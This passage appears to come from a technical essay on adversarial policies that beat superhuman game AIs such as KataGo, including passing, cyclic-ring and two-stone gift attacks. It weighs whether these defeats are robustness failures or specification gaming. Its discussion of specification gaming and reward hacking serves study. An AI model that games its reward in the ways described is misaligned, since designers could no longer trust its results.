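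This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Wang and colleagues trained it with about as much computing as a single V100 GPU does in 20 days, 0.13% of what KataGo's training used. It loses to amateurs, as does the later adversary that beat KataGo when KataGo used search.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 more games. KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. It predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head predicted the adversary's success rate almost exactly, so a neural network can evaluate these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because they were very different from those in the games it had played against itself.

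Simple opponents could also provoke the mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that played random legal moves and passed whenever that would win the game. It won every game against a KataGo network that was about a quarter of the way through training and again played without search. The strongest network did better, but it still lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played random moves near the edge of the board.

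A small amount of search largely protects KataGo from the passing adversary. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard version. A version that also simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. Search probably helps because it uses the real score instead of the value head's estimate once a simulated line of play reaches two passes in a row. KataGo therefore only has to look two moves ahead, at its own pass and the reply, to discover that it would lose.

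The result at 32 visits may not hold for every passing attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the 2022 workshop version, reports a win rate above 50% against KataGo using enough search to be nearly superhuman, and also describes the attack as tricking KataGo into ending the game prematurely. The two versions may have used differently trained adversaries. The adversary that failed at 32 visits had trained only against KataGo without search.

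Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that lets it pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is already completely safe. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which confirms that it had been winning because KataGo passed too early. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and with 2,048 visits it won 461 of 1,000.

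The patch created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass. The patched program could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions and wait. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5.

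### Does the scoring make it a technicality?

The obvious objection is that KataGo had really won these games. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and counted a large victory for KataGo. On this view, the adversary exploited a simplified scoring rule, and KataGo merely stopped when a sensible player would have. Some people suggested that KataGo passed because its makers had trained or configured it to behave like a human. KataGo does have an optional setting that encourages friendly passing, and an output that predicts which stones are dead.

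Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched those features off, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to play by. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to play differently under different scoring systems. KataGo's improvement with search also supports their reply, since the search applies the scoring rule that the network ignored.

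Their reply is slightly weaker than it sounds. KataGo was trained on many combinations of rules, and KataGo's developer estimated that this version of Tromp-Taylor, though the most common, made up only a few percent of the total. The share rises to 10% or perhaps 20% if it includes rule sets that differ only in details that should not matter here, such as self-capture and ko. The network may therefore have had less practice at finishing games under these rules than "trained on them" suggests. The attack also worked best on KataGo without search, and most people would use search against a strong opponent.

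Suppose the reply is right and the designers wanted KataGo to win under whatever rules they gave it. Then $R$ equals $R^*$, and KataGo scores −1 on both in a position it could have won by playing on. That is a robustness failure, even if unfamiliarity with the rules caused part of it.

Now suppose the critics are right and the designers wanted KataGo to win under human scoring. Then $R$ and $R^*$ differ, because the software gives KataGo −1 for games that deserve +1. The reward is misspecified, but KataGo has not gamed it, because specification gaming requires a high $R$ and a low $R^*$, and KataGo has a low $R$ and a high $R^*$. If anything, KataGo did what its designers wanted despite a reward that should have trained it to do otherwise. The adversary has the high $R$, so on this reading the adversary is gaming the rules, assuming its makers wanted wins that a human would recognize.

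KataGo is not a specification gamer under either reading. The readings differ on whether it failed at all, and Wang and colleagues have the better case that it did, because they held KataGo to the rules it had been given as input. The repair also fits a robustness failure. Wang and colleagues left the reward and the scoring rule unchanged and restricted only what KataGo could do, so their fix is neither of the two repairs that Dharna and colleagues associate with reward hacking.

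The scoring dispute doesn't apply to every attack on KataGo. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, the adversary won by capturing a large group of stones, and KataGo loses those games under human scoring too.

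## Opponents that training never supplied

When the adversary wins by capturing stones, the agent's loss is not due to a flaw in the reward or the rules. Training averages the reward only over the opponents the agent meets, so even if the reward is exact, an agent with an excellent average can still lose to one particular opponent nearly every time.

### An average and a worst case

Write $D$ for the opponent distribution, the mix of opponents that the agent meets in training. As before, $J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns against opponent $\sigma$. Training tries to raise the expected payoff

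$$J_D(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over opponents drawn from $D$. Exploitability ignores that average and depends only on the most damaging opponent. If the players take each seat equally often, the value of the game is zero and exploitability is simply what the best opponent wins per game. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary wins more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. That comes to at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 points per game, out of a possible 1, so KataGo's exploitability at those settings is at least 0.94.

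A policy can perform well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. Suppose a policy plays well except in one set of positions, where it always makes a mistake that loses the game, and these positions come up in 0.1% of its self-play games. Correcting only that mistake would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, because its play in all other games would stay the same. It would take about a million games between the two versions to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

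Then the policy meets an opponent that can steer 97% of games into those positions. The uncorrected policy loses all of those games, so it loses at least 97% overall. It makes the same mistake as before, which can lose it at most a fraction $p$ of all games, where $p$ is how often the positions come up. The opponent has raised $p$ from 0.001 to 0.97.

Positions that appear in 0.1% of games are probably not rare enough to explain a real weakness in KataGo. It trained on about 57 million games, so about 57,000 would include such positions, and a network could learn a good deal from that many. A weakness that remains after so much training probably involves much rarer positions, or positions that are hard for the network to learn for some other reason.

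### What self-play promises

Self-play seems likely to protect against such weaknesses, because the agent's opponent improves whenever the agent does. Wang and colleagues point out that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

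The proof does not cover every kind of self-play, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Ding's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes several versions of self-play. In the simplest, each player in turn learns the best response to the other's latest policy. If one player starts with rock, the other learns paper, the first then learns scissors, and the second learns rock, which restarts the cycle. Each new policy always beats the previous one, yet each is as exploitable as a policy can be.

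In fictitious self-play, a player learns the best response to an equal mix of all its opponent's past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, if that mix is one rock and one paper, the best response is paper, which averages 0.5 points. After two more papers join the mix, scissors averages 0.5 points and paper only 0.25, so the player switches to scissors. As this continues, the mix approaches one third of each, which nobody can exploit.

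A Go program's training differs from fictitious self-play in two ways. Fictitious self-play needs an exact best response at every step, whereas a Go program adjusts its network a little at a time. The unexploitable policy in fictitious self-play is the mix of all past policies, but a Go program normally plays with a single network. Ding cites stronger guarantees for some newer algorithms, which find a nearly unexploitable policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of positions and moves. These guarantees rely on an exploration rule that favors whatever the players have not yet tried, and they don't help with Go because they hold for games small enough to store in a table, and Go has far too many positions.

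Real self-play can therefore fail by cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, when an agent gets better against its current opponent but loses the ability to beat an earlier one. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, guarded against this with a method that takes little extra compute. Their agent plays an online strategy game in which two armies fight on a partly hidden map. It trained only against its current self, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For actual play, they averaged the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, expecting this to preserve skills against opponents that the latest network no longer met. After early training, the averaged network always beat the latest one, by a margin equivalent to winning about 59% of games. This fits their explanation, although averaging may also help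 simply by smoothing out abrupt changes.

Self-play can also leave positions unexplored. Suppose a network wrongly evaluates a position as safe for White. The copy that plays Black makes the same evaluation, so it is unlikely to steer toward the position and may not find the winning attack if it gets there. If neither copy exploits the mistake, training doesn't correct it. Random moves and tree search will uncover the simpler mistakes, so Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have already removed the exploits that are easy to find.

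Gleave and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which training settles at a local equilibrium. Neither player can then gain from a small change to its policy, even though a very different policy would win easily. An adversary that starts from random weights is not limited to small changes from the victim's style, so they expected their attack to work even on victims in a local equilibrium.

### Beating one player without being better

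A stronger player would beat KataGo and the amateurs alike, whereas the adversary beats KataGo and loses to most amateurs. Results that run in a circle like this are non-transitive, and playing strength cannot produce them if strength is a single number. The Elo system, which ranks chess players and many game programs, gives each player such a number, and the probability that A beats B is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

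where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two ratings. A win rate of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 604 points. Let $a$, $k$ and $m$ be the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and an amateur. Whatever the ratings are,

$$(a-k)+(k-m)+(m-a)=0$$

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary, so each would need a higher rating than the player it beats. No set of ratings can satisfy all three conditions. The adversary must therefore win because of something specific to KataGo.

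For the same reason, a leaderboard rating is a poor way to find this kind of weakness. It only summarizes results against the opponents who happened to play. The Generals.io agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public ladder, and it beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67. These results are strong evidence of how the agent performs against humans, who had two months to study an agent that never changed, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a program trained for millions of games to beat it.

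Wang and colleagues also cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, non-transitivity should mostly affect beginners, not a program as strong as KataGo. But it still affects KataGo, which loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat.

### A runner that does better blind

Gleave and colleagues had already found such a circle among simulated robots. Other researchers had trained these robots in pairs by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. They rewarded the robots mainly for winning, with some extra guidance at the start of training. Gleave and colleagues then trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

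In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. An adversarial blocker stopped it in 86% while lying on the ground in a contorted position. The runner fell over by itself, without being touched.

Perhaps any strange opponent would have had this effect, since the runner had only ever met blockers that behaved normally. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a blocker that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Each won less than 1% of games. (In the penalty-kick game, random and motionless goalkeepers won between 30% and 50%, so some of those victims had trouble with much simpler opponents.)

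They also recorded the activity of 128 units in a victim's network while it played a normal opponent, fitted a statistical model to those recordings, and calculated how probable the activity was under that model when the victim played other opponents. Activity was least probable against the adversary. It was only slightly more probable against the random opponent, but that opponent almost always lost in You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activity can't fully explain the victim's losses. The adversary seems to have found the particular unusual positions that make the runner fall.

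The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements from the runner, replacing its view of the blocker's body with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the runner's other inputs and its network unchanged. The runner then lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, up from 47%, but went from losing 86% of games against the adversary to winning 99%.

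This rules out the possibility that the adversary wins by getting in the way, because it would get in the way of a blind runner too. It also shows that the runner had all the skill it needed. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, since it can ignore what doesn't help. The runner had not learned when to ignore its opponent, and its training had given it no reason to.

The four results form a cycle among two blockers and two runners. The adversary beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the blind runner, which beats the adversary. The reward for crossing the line was the same in all these games.

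The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In a sumo game, falling over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when it observes more of what the adversary controls. The four-legged body accounts for 15 numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for the humanoid one. But the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall over, so this comparison only weakly supports the idea.

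### Training an exploiter to measure a weakness

Researchers have since used the same method to measure how exploitable other agents are. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this exploiter won 90% of games when AlphaZero used no search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

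A smaller game can give a very different result. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which each player holds some hidden digits and bids on how often a digit occurs in all the hands together. In the two-player version with three digits each, Solly won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players. It won 44% of 1,000 hands against an exploiter, losing an average of 0.12 units per hand.

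The exploiter did little better than the humans, and Solly played only 100 hands against humans, so the difference could easily be chance. This is roughly what theory predicts, because Solly's training method has strong guarantees of reaching equilibrium in two-player games and the game is tiny compared with Go. The three-player version has no such guarantee. There, exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round against a Solly that had barely begun training, but only about 0.25 against a fully trained one. A player who won every round by a successful bid would get 2 units per round. Self-play removed most but not all of the weakness that these exploiters could find.

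Like any result from a trained exploiter, these figures are lower bounds. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter network with hidden layers four times as large, and it did not win more. Ding's thesis shows how much this matters. In experiments that first appeared in 2022, Ding and colleagues trained agents by several methods on six two-player video games, then trained an exploiter against each agent. In Boxing, where 100 points is a knockout, the exploiter beat an agent trained by simple self-play by about 99 points. The exploiter trained against an agent from a method that solves for an equilibrium at every step lost by 90.

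A true best response cannot lose on average in a game like this, since it could break even by copying its opponent. The score of −90 therefore shows that the exploiter failed to learn, and a better one might still have found a weakness. In games small enough to solve exactly, the same kind of exploiter lost only slightly to a perfect policy, so it seems to be a good test for weaknesses in those games but a less certain one in Boxing.

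In Boxing, simple self-play sometimes produced an agent that stood in a corner and avoided all contact. This worked against opponents that had never learned to look for it there, but the agent was almost helpless once the exploiter learned to reach the corner.

### Do the opponents belong to the specification?

Everyone in this debate can accept these facts and still disagree about whether the designers specified the wrong thing, because "specification" has a narrow and a wide meaning.

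In the narrow sense, the specification is the reward. Leike and colleagues used the word this way when they classified a problem as one of robustness if $R$ equals $R^*$. KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning, so its defeats are a robustness failure. The choice of training opponents was part of the designers' method for achieving a correctly stated aim.

In the wide sense, the specification covers everything the designers chose that affects which policy scores best, including the opponents. Suppose the designers wanted a program that does well against its toughest opponent, $\min_{\sigma}J(\pi,\sigma)$, but trained one to do well on average, $J_D(\pi)$. A policy with a high average and a terrible worst case then looks just like an agent that games its specification, where $J_D$ is the stated objective and the minimum is the intended one.

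Poker gives the wide view its best support. An equilibrium player is safe against everybody, but it earns less than it could from opponents who play badly. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) wanted an agent that would also take money from weak players. They left the game's payoffs unchanged and added weak players to the training opponents, such as one that raises at almost every turn and one that nearly always folds. They also gave the agent a memory of earlier hands. In Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with only six cards, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from the weak players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained by self-play alone. Both agents roughly broke even against an equilibrium player.

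Much of the gain depended on the memory, since the same agent with its memory switched off won only 0.54 per hand from these players. Even so, the researchers expressed what they wanted through their choice of opponents, so it would be odd to count only the payoffs as the specification.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also define specification broadly. They trace misalignment to a specification that is either incorrect or underspecified. An incorrect specification rewards something the designers did not want, and leads to specification gaming. They say the fault can lie in the reward function or in the training data. For a game-playing agent, those data come from games against its opponents. A specification is underspecified if several goals fit it equally well in training but lead to different behavior in new situations,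 which can result in goal misgeneralization.

This distinction helps settle the dispute because we can then ask whether the average objective ever favors an exploitable policy. It can in poker if all the training opponents fold too often. The policy with the highest average winnings then bluffs more than an equilibrium player would, and an opponent who noticed could profit by calling. If the designers wanted safe play, that objective would be the wrong specification.

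In Go, by contrast, a policy never has to be exploitable to get the highest possible average result against its training opponents. Go has no hidden information or luck, and Wang and colleagues' komi rules out draws, so one side can force a win from every position. A policy could play a winning move whenever it has one, and otherwise play the move most likely to lead the training opponents into a mistake. It would be unexploitable, because no opponent could stop it from winning a position in which it can force a win. It would also have the highest possible average against any set of training opponents, because it would win every position where it can force a win and have the best chance of winning the others.

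The average objective for Go is therefore not incorrect in Shah and colleagues' sense. In the invented example, the corrected policy also had a higher average win rate than the flawed one, by up to 0.1 percentage points. If the positions had never come up in training, the two policies would have scored the same, and the objective would have been underspecified.

A defender of the wide view can reply that no real network plays perfectly. A network with limited size and training may become more accurate in common positions by becoming less accurate in rare ones. Training for average performance could then produce a different network from training for the worst case, even though perfect play would satisfy both goals. This is a fair point, and its importance depends on how much ordinary strength a program must give up to fix a rare weakness.

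On both views, better training opponents should help, so evidence that they do doesn't favor either. The views differ on whether a better learning algorithm would help if the opponents stayed the same. If the objective is wrong, a better learner should be at least as exploitable, since a better learner would still have gone in circles in CoastRunners. If the objective is right but the agent has learned it imperfectly, a better learner should be harder to exploit, at least in positions that training sometimes reaches.

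Solly became much less exploitable as it trained, and KataGo's strongest network was better than an early one at resisting programs that moved at random. Both results fit the second prediction, but neither is a clean test of it, because in self-play the opponents improve along with the agent.

Each view has drawbacks. The narrow one can make a design sound better than it is. "The specification was correct" is true of KataGo's reward, but it should not reassure anyone who relies on a similar system for protection against attackers. The designers also chose how KataGo would meet its opponents, and under the narrow view that choice counts only as a shortcoming of training.

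The wide view has to assume that the designers wanted the best worst-case result, which they may not have. KataGo's developers may have wanted a program that beats the people and programs it normally plays, in which case optimizing the average was close to what they wanted. It is also hard to say what they specified, because in self-play nobody writes down the opponent distribution, and, as Straka and colleagues note, it shifts whenever the agent changes. Even designers who do want the best worst-case result cannot train on it directly in a game as large as Go, because nobody can compute the minimum over all opponents.

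The most serious problem with the wide view is that it leaves almost no robustness failures. Whenever an agent fails in conditions that training did not include, someone can say that the designers should have specified training that included them. Every such failure then counts as a specification failure, and an engineer can no longer use the term to decide whether to change the reward. Shah and colleagues separate the two problems when they propose remedies. They first want a training signal that distinguishes good behavior from bad, which KataGo already had, and then "robust training", which widens the range of situations in which the system learns from that signal.

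Shah and colleagues also use the term "mistake" for harm that a system causes without knowing that it will, which they attribute to a lack of capability or information. KataGo's defeats mostly look like mistakes, since its value head can predict a win with near certainty one move before it loses. The fit is imperfect because they describe mistakes as cases without an adversary and count anything represented in the system as something it knows.

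Underspecification alone does not make the failure one of goals. If training never reaches a position, the average training reward cannot distinguish an agent that has a goal other than winning from one that aims to win but misjudges the position.

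## What the Go networks get wrong

Evidence from inside KataGo's network can help to show whether it misjudges the positions in which it loses or aims at something other than winning. The value head estimates the chance of winning at every move, so researchers can compare its estimates with the results. If the defeats are capability misgeneralization, the estimates should be badly wrong in the games KataGo loses, and some feature of those positions should explain the error. (Whether a wrong estimate could itself amount to a wrong goal is a further question.)

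### How the adversary captures a ring

Wang and colleagues call their stronger attacker the cyclic adversary because it wins by capturing a group of stones that forms a loop. An expert player on their team analyzed a typical game move by move. In that game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the patch against early passing.

The adversary played badly from the start. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage by then. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board, which a good player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it played near the edges and let KataGo take the center.

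At move 74 the adversary started to surround the black stones next to its dead group, and it took more than 100 moves to finish. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo left many of these moves unanswered because it was already so strong in that area. Meanwhile KataGo's stones joined into a complete ring, with white stones inside and around it.

Black can still save a ring like this by connecting it to another black group, capturing some of the stones around it, or capturing the ones inside. KataGo's last chance to do so was move 189, but it played elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring and KataGo's huge lead. The game went on for another 109 moves.

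The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but let it escape, sometimes because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, usually with moves that a player with a big lead might make anyway to finish the game. These wins are therefore poor evidence that KataGo could judge the rings correctly.

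### How much search helps

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Patch against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, since each covers only 50 games, but the overall decline is too large to be chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and even then KataGo lost most of its games.

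Against the passing attack, KataGo only had to look two moves ahead, but capturing a ring takes more moves. If a simulated line of play stops before the capture, its score comes from the value head, which still rates the ring as safe. Only lines that reach the capture can correct this mistake, and the number of possible lines grows quickly with each extra move.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo would need to avoid losing moves. They took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. With 5,000 visits it preferred a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 visits in eight. These positions came from games against an older version of the adversary. The final version had trained against KataGo with more search, and it set its traps further ahead. When KataGo used 10 million visits against it, its last chance to avoid the capture came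 on average 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in the older games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

### A wrong estimate and a single stone

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Part of that confidence is justified, because KataGo has a winning position as long as it can still save the ring. A high estimate is clearly wrong once the ring can't be saved, but according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website where the researchers publish their games, the estimate can stay high for many moves after that. The adversary's own value head was less confident in these games, and its estimates changed much more gradually.

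Wang and colleagues then looked for the source of the error inside the network. They took a position with a ring and changed the color of one stone so that the ring was no longer closed. The same groups were still alive, with the same liberties and the same best next moves, and the score changed by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers ran both positions through the network and compared the activations, the numbers each layer computes. Each layer produces 256 maps of the board, called channels. The two positions looked fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in other pairs of positions, and when the researchers compared this network with a later one trained on rings. They did not stand out when the ring was already broken and the researchers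 changed a stone that did not affect it.

This is good evidence that the network responds to the closed ring itself rather than to strange-looking boards in general, but weaker evidence about where the mistake begins. Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the retrained network already differed substantially from the old one a few layers earlier. They also compared the channels without altering them. Changing those activations to see whether the wrong evaluation disappears would be a stronger test.

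### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point receives information only from the points next to it. Information about a distant liberty has to travel from neighbor to neighbor, one layer at a time. Wu thinks the network therefore learned a simple way to count liberties, by passing a running total along the stones of a group. For example, if three liberties lie to the east of a stone and the stone touches one more, the network passes a total of four to the next stone to the west.

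Write $\ell_i$ for the number of liberties that stone $i$ touches, and $m_{i\to j}$ for the total that goes from stone $i$ to its neighbor $j$. Then

$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. The estimate for the whole group, as it stands at stone $i$, is $\ell_i$ plus all the totals that arrive there.

In a straight row of 16 stones with four liberties, each touching a different stone, the totals moving east include all the liberties to the west, and the totals moving west include all those to the east. The totals stop growing once they have travelled the length of the row, and the estimate at every stone is then four, which is correct.

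If the 16 stones instead form a closed square, five to a side, again with four liberties, the totals never reach an end. After 16 layers, the clockwise and counterclockwise totals have each gone all the way around, and each contains all four liberties. The estimate at a stone that touches no liberty itself is then eight. After 32 layers it is 16, so a group in serious danger looks very safe.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares the error to a common programming bug. A program that explores a network of connections without recording where it has been works on branching structures but goes around loops forever. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to recognize them.

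Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games, not counting those where the group is safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The simple method is therefore right in more than 99.9% of games, and training does little to replace it with one that is harder to learn. This would explain how the weakness survived so much self-play.

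Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. KataGo consistently misjudges a group that surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. If he leaves the enemy stones surrounded but breaks the link, the error goes away. It makes no difference whether most of the liberties are outside the ring or shared with the group inside. He also reports that KataGo's estimates changed dramatically within two months once a few tenths of a percent of its training games began from positions with rings. He is more than 70% confident that his account is right in outline.

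### Doubts about the count

Wu was replying to someone who thought miscounting could not fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. He answered that this supports his explanation, since the ring must be what matters if KataGo copes with such liberties when there is no large ring. His argument is convincing about the ring, but double counting is only one of several faulty methods that could fail on rings.

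Wu's account also doesn't easily explain why KataGo often still rates a game as won when a ring is close to capture. Such a ring has very few liberties left, and KataGo doesn't have to count small numbers of liberties. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary code counts liberties and supplies the result as part of the network's input. In KataGo's original design, this input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so miscounting should matter only for larger numbers.

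Miscounted eyes may explain this. In a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes the network as counting both eyes and liberties as it moves along a group. If it counted one eye twice, the group would seem to have two eyes and therefore be alive, however few liberties it had. Alternatively, the network may have the right number, but other considerations may outweigh it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override the results of looking ahead, so a network can calculate correctly and still not act on the result.

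Players in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* also noticed that when the adversary owns the ring, KataGo sometimes starts a complicated fight or plays elsewhere instead of simply killing it. One poster took KataGo's errors about both players' rings as a sign that the network had not learned the concept. These errors are also consistent with double counting, which would make a ring of either color look too safe.

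The most serious doubt is about the role of convolutions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information within a single layer. It also lost to a cyclic attack. They report that a hybrid of the two designs, which *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced, was more robust but still vulnerable. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea how a transformer would do. The result makes it unlikely that convolutions are the only cause. But a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without checking for repeats, since that is simpler and almost always right, so the more general part of Wu's explanation could still be right.

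For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and tested it against the original cyclic adversary during training. The network became more vulnerable as it became stronger, which is surprising if it is vulnerable because it has not learned enough. Perhaps a very weak network has not yet acquired the shortcut that the attack exploits. One of KataGo's early networks also held up better than its successors against one of the adversary's earlier strategies, and Wang and colleagues suggest a different reason. When far ahead, it often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. On either explanation, ordinary self-play makes a network stronger without making it less vulnerable, probably because it so rarely produces a ring that affects the result.

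Finding the counting method inside a network would be the best way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so. The closest study, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, examines how the program Leela Zero reads ladders, a tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. A commenter there points out that Leela Zero sometimes cannot tell when a large group is one move from capture, and concludes that these networks learn many heuristics that nearly always work instead of a correct general method. That agrees with Wu's account, but it is still inferred from behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes the work on Leela Zero as limited to divergence metrics, which measure how far the network's move preferences partway through its computation differ from its final ones.

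### Giving away two stones

KataGo has at least one weakness that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had already been trained on rings. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, although the researchers estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

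The gift attack depends on the rule against recreating an earlier position. Suppose the adversary has a dead group in KataGo's territory, with a single KataGo stone beside it. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first for no good reason, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would naturally reply by capturing the stone that took them, but the rule forbids this because it would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added its second stone. The adversary can use the delay to make a second eye, which brings its dead group to life.

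*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes one such game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. At move 206 it began repeatedly offering two stones, which was harmless until the adversary completed an eye at the top of the board. After that, any further offer there was dangerous. KataGo gave away two more stones at move 344, the adversary captured them, and two moves later its group had two eyes. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366 and decided the game.

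Tseng and colleagues find this strange. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. KataGo also trained under the rule, and its input marks any move the rule forbids. That mark probably comes too late to help, though, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the two stones are gone.

Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions stay the same when he changes the version of the repetition rule. He points out that the choice of version almost never affects the best move. The shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralized and treats the shape as harmless everywhere, including the rare cases in which the rule reverses the result.

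A commenter on *Beyond the board*, a post about these attacks, suggested that the disaster might be too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Wu disagreed because the disaster is only two or three moves away, and both the policy and value heads get it wrong. The short distance would explain why more search works better against the gift attack than against rings.

If Wu is right about both attacks, KataGo relies on one shortcut for counting and another for repetition. Each gives the right answer in nearly every game KataGo plays against itself, so neither does much harm until an opponent looks for positions where it fails.

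### Other programs and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo. To test whether it had found a flaw specific to one set of weights, Wang and colleagues ran it, without further training, against two other programs that play better than any human. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs.

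These rates are low but remarkable for such a weak player. In the discussion where Wu set out his theory, one of the adversary's makers pointed out that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best players in the world. The adversary won these games by capturing rings. Wu also tried Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions, and all three badly misjudged rings. He thinks the win rates are low mainly because nobody trained an adversary against those programs. But they are all convolutional networks that learned by self-play, so the results can't show whether the architecture or the self-play causes the errors.

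People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned to do it without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each played with 100,000 visits. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of these records, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 wins in 15 against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

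An amateur on the forum also tried it and beat a KataGo bot that used only 50 playouts per move (a measure of search similar to visits). That game used Japanese rules, so the win did not depend on the computer scoring that the passing attack exploits.

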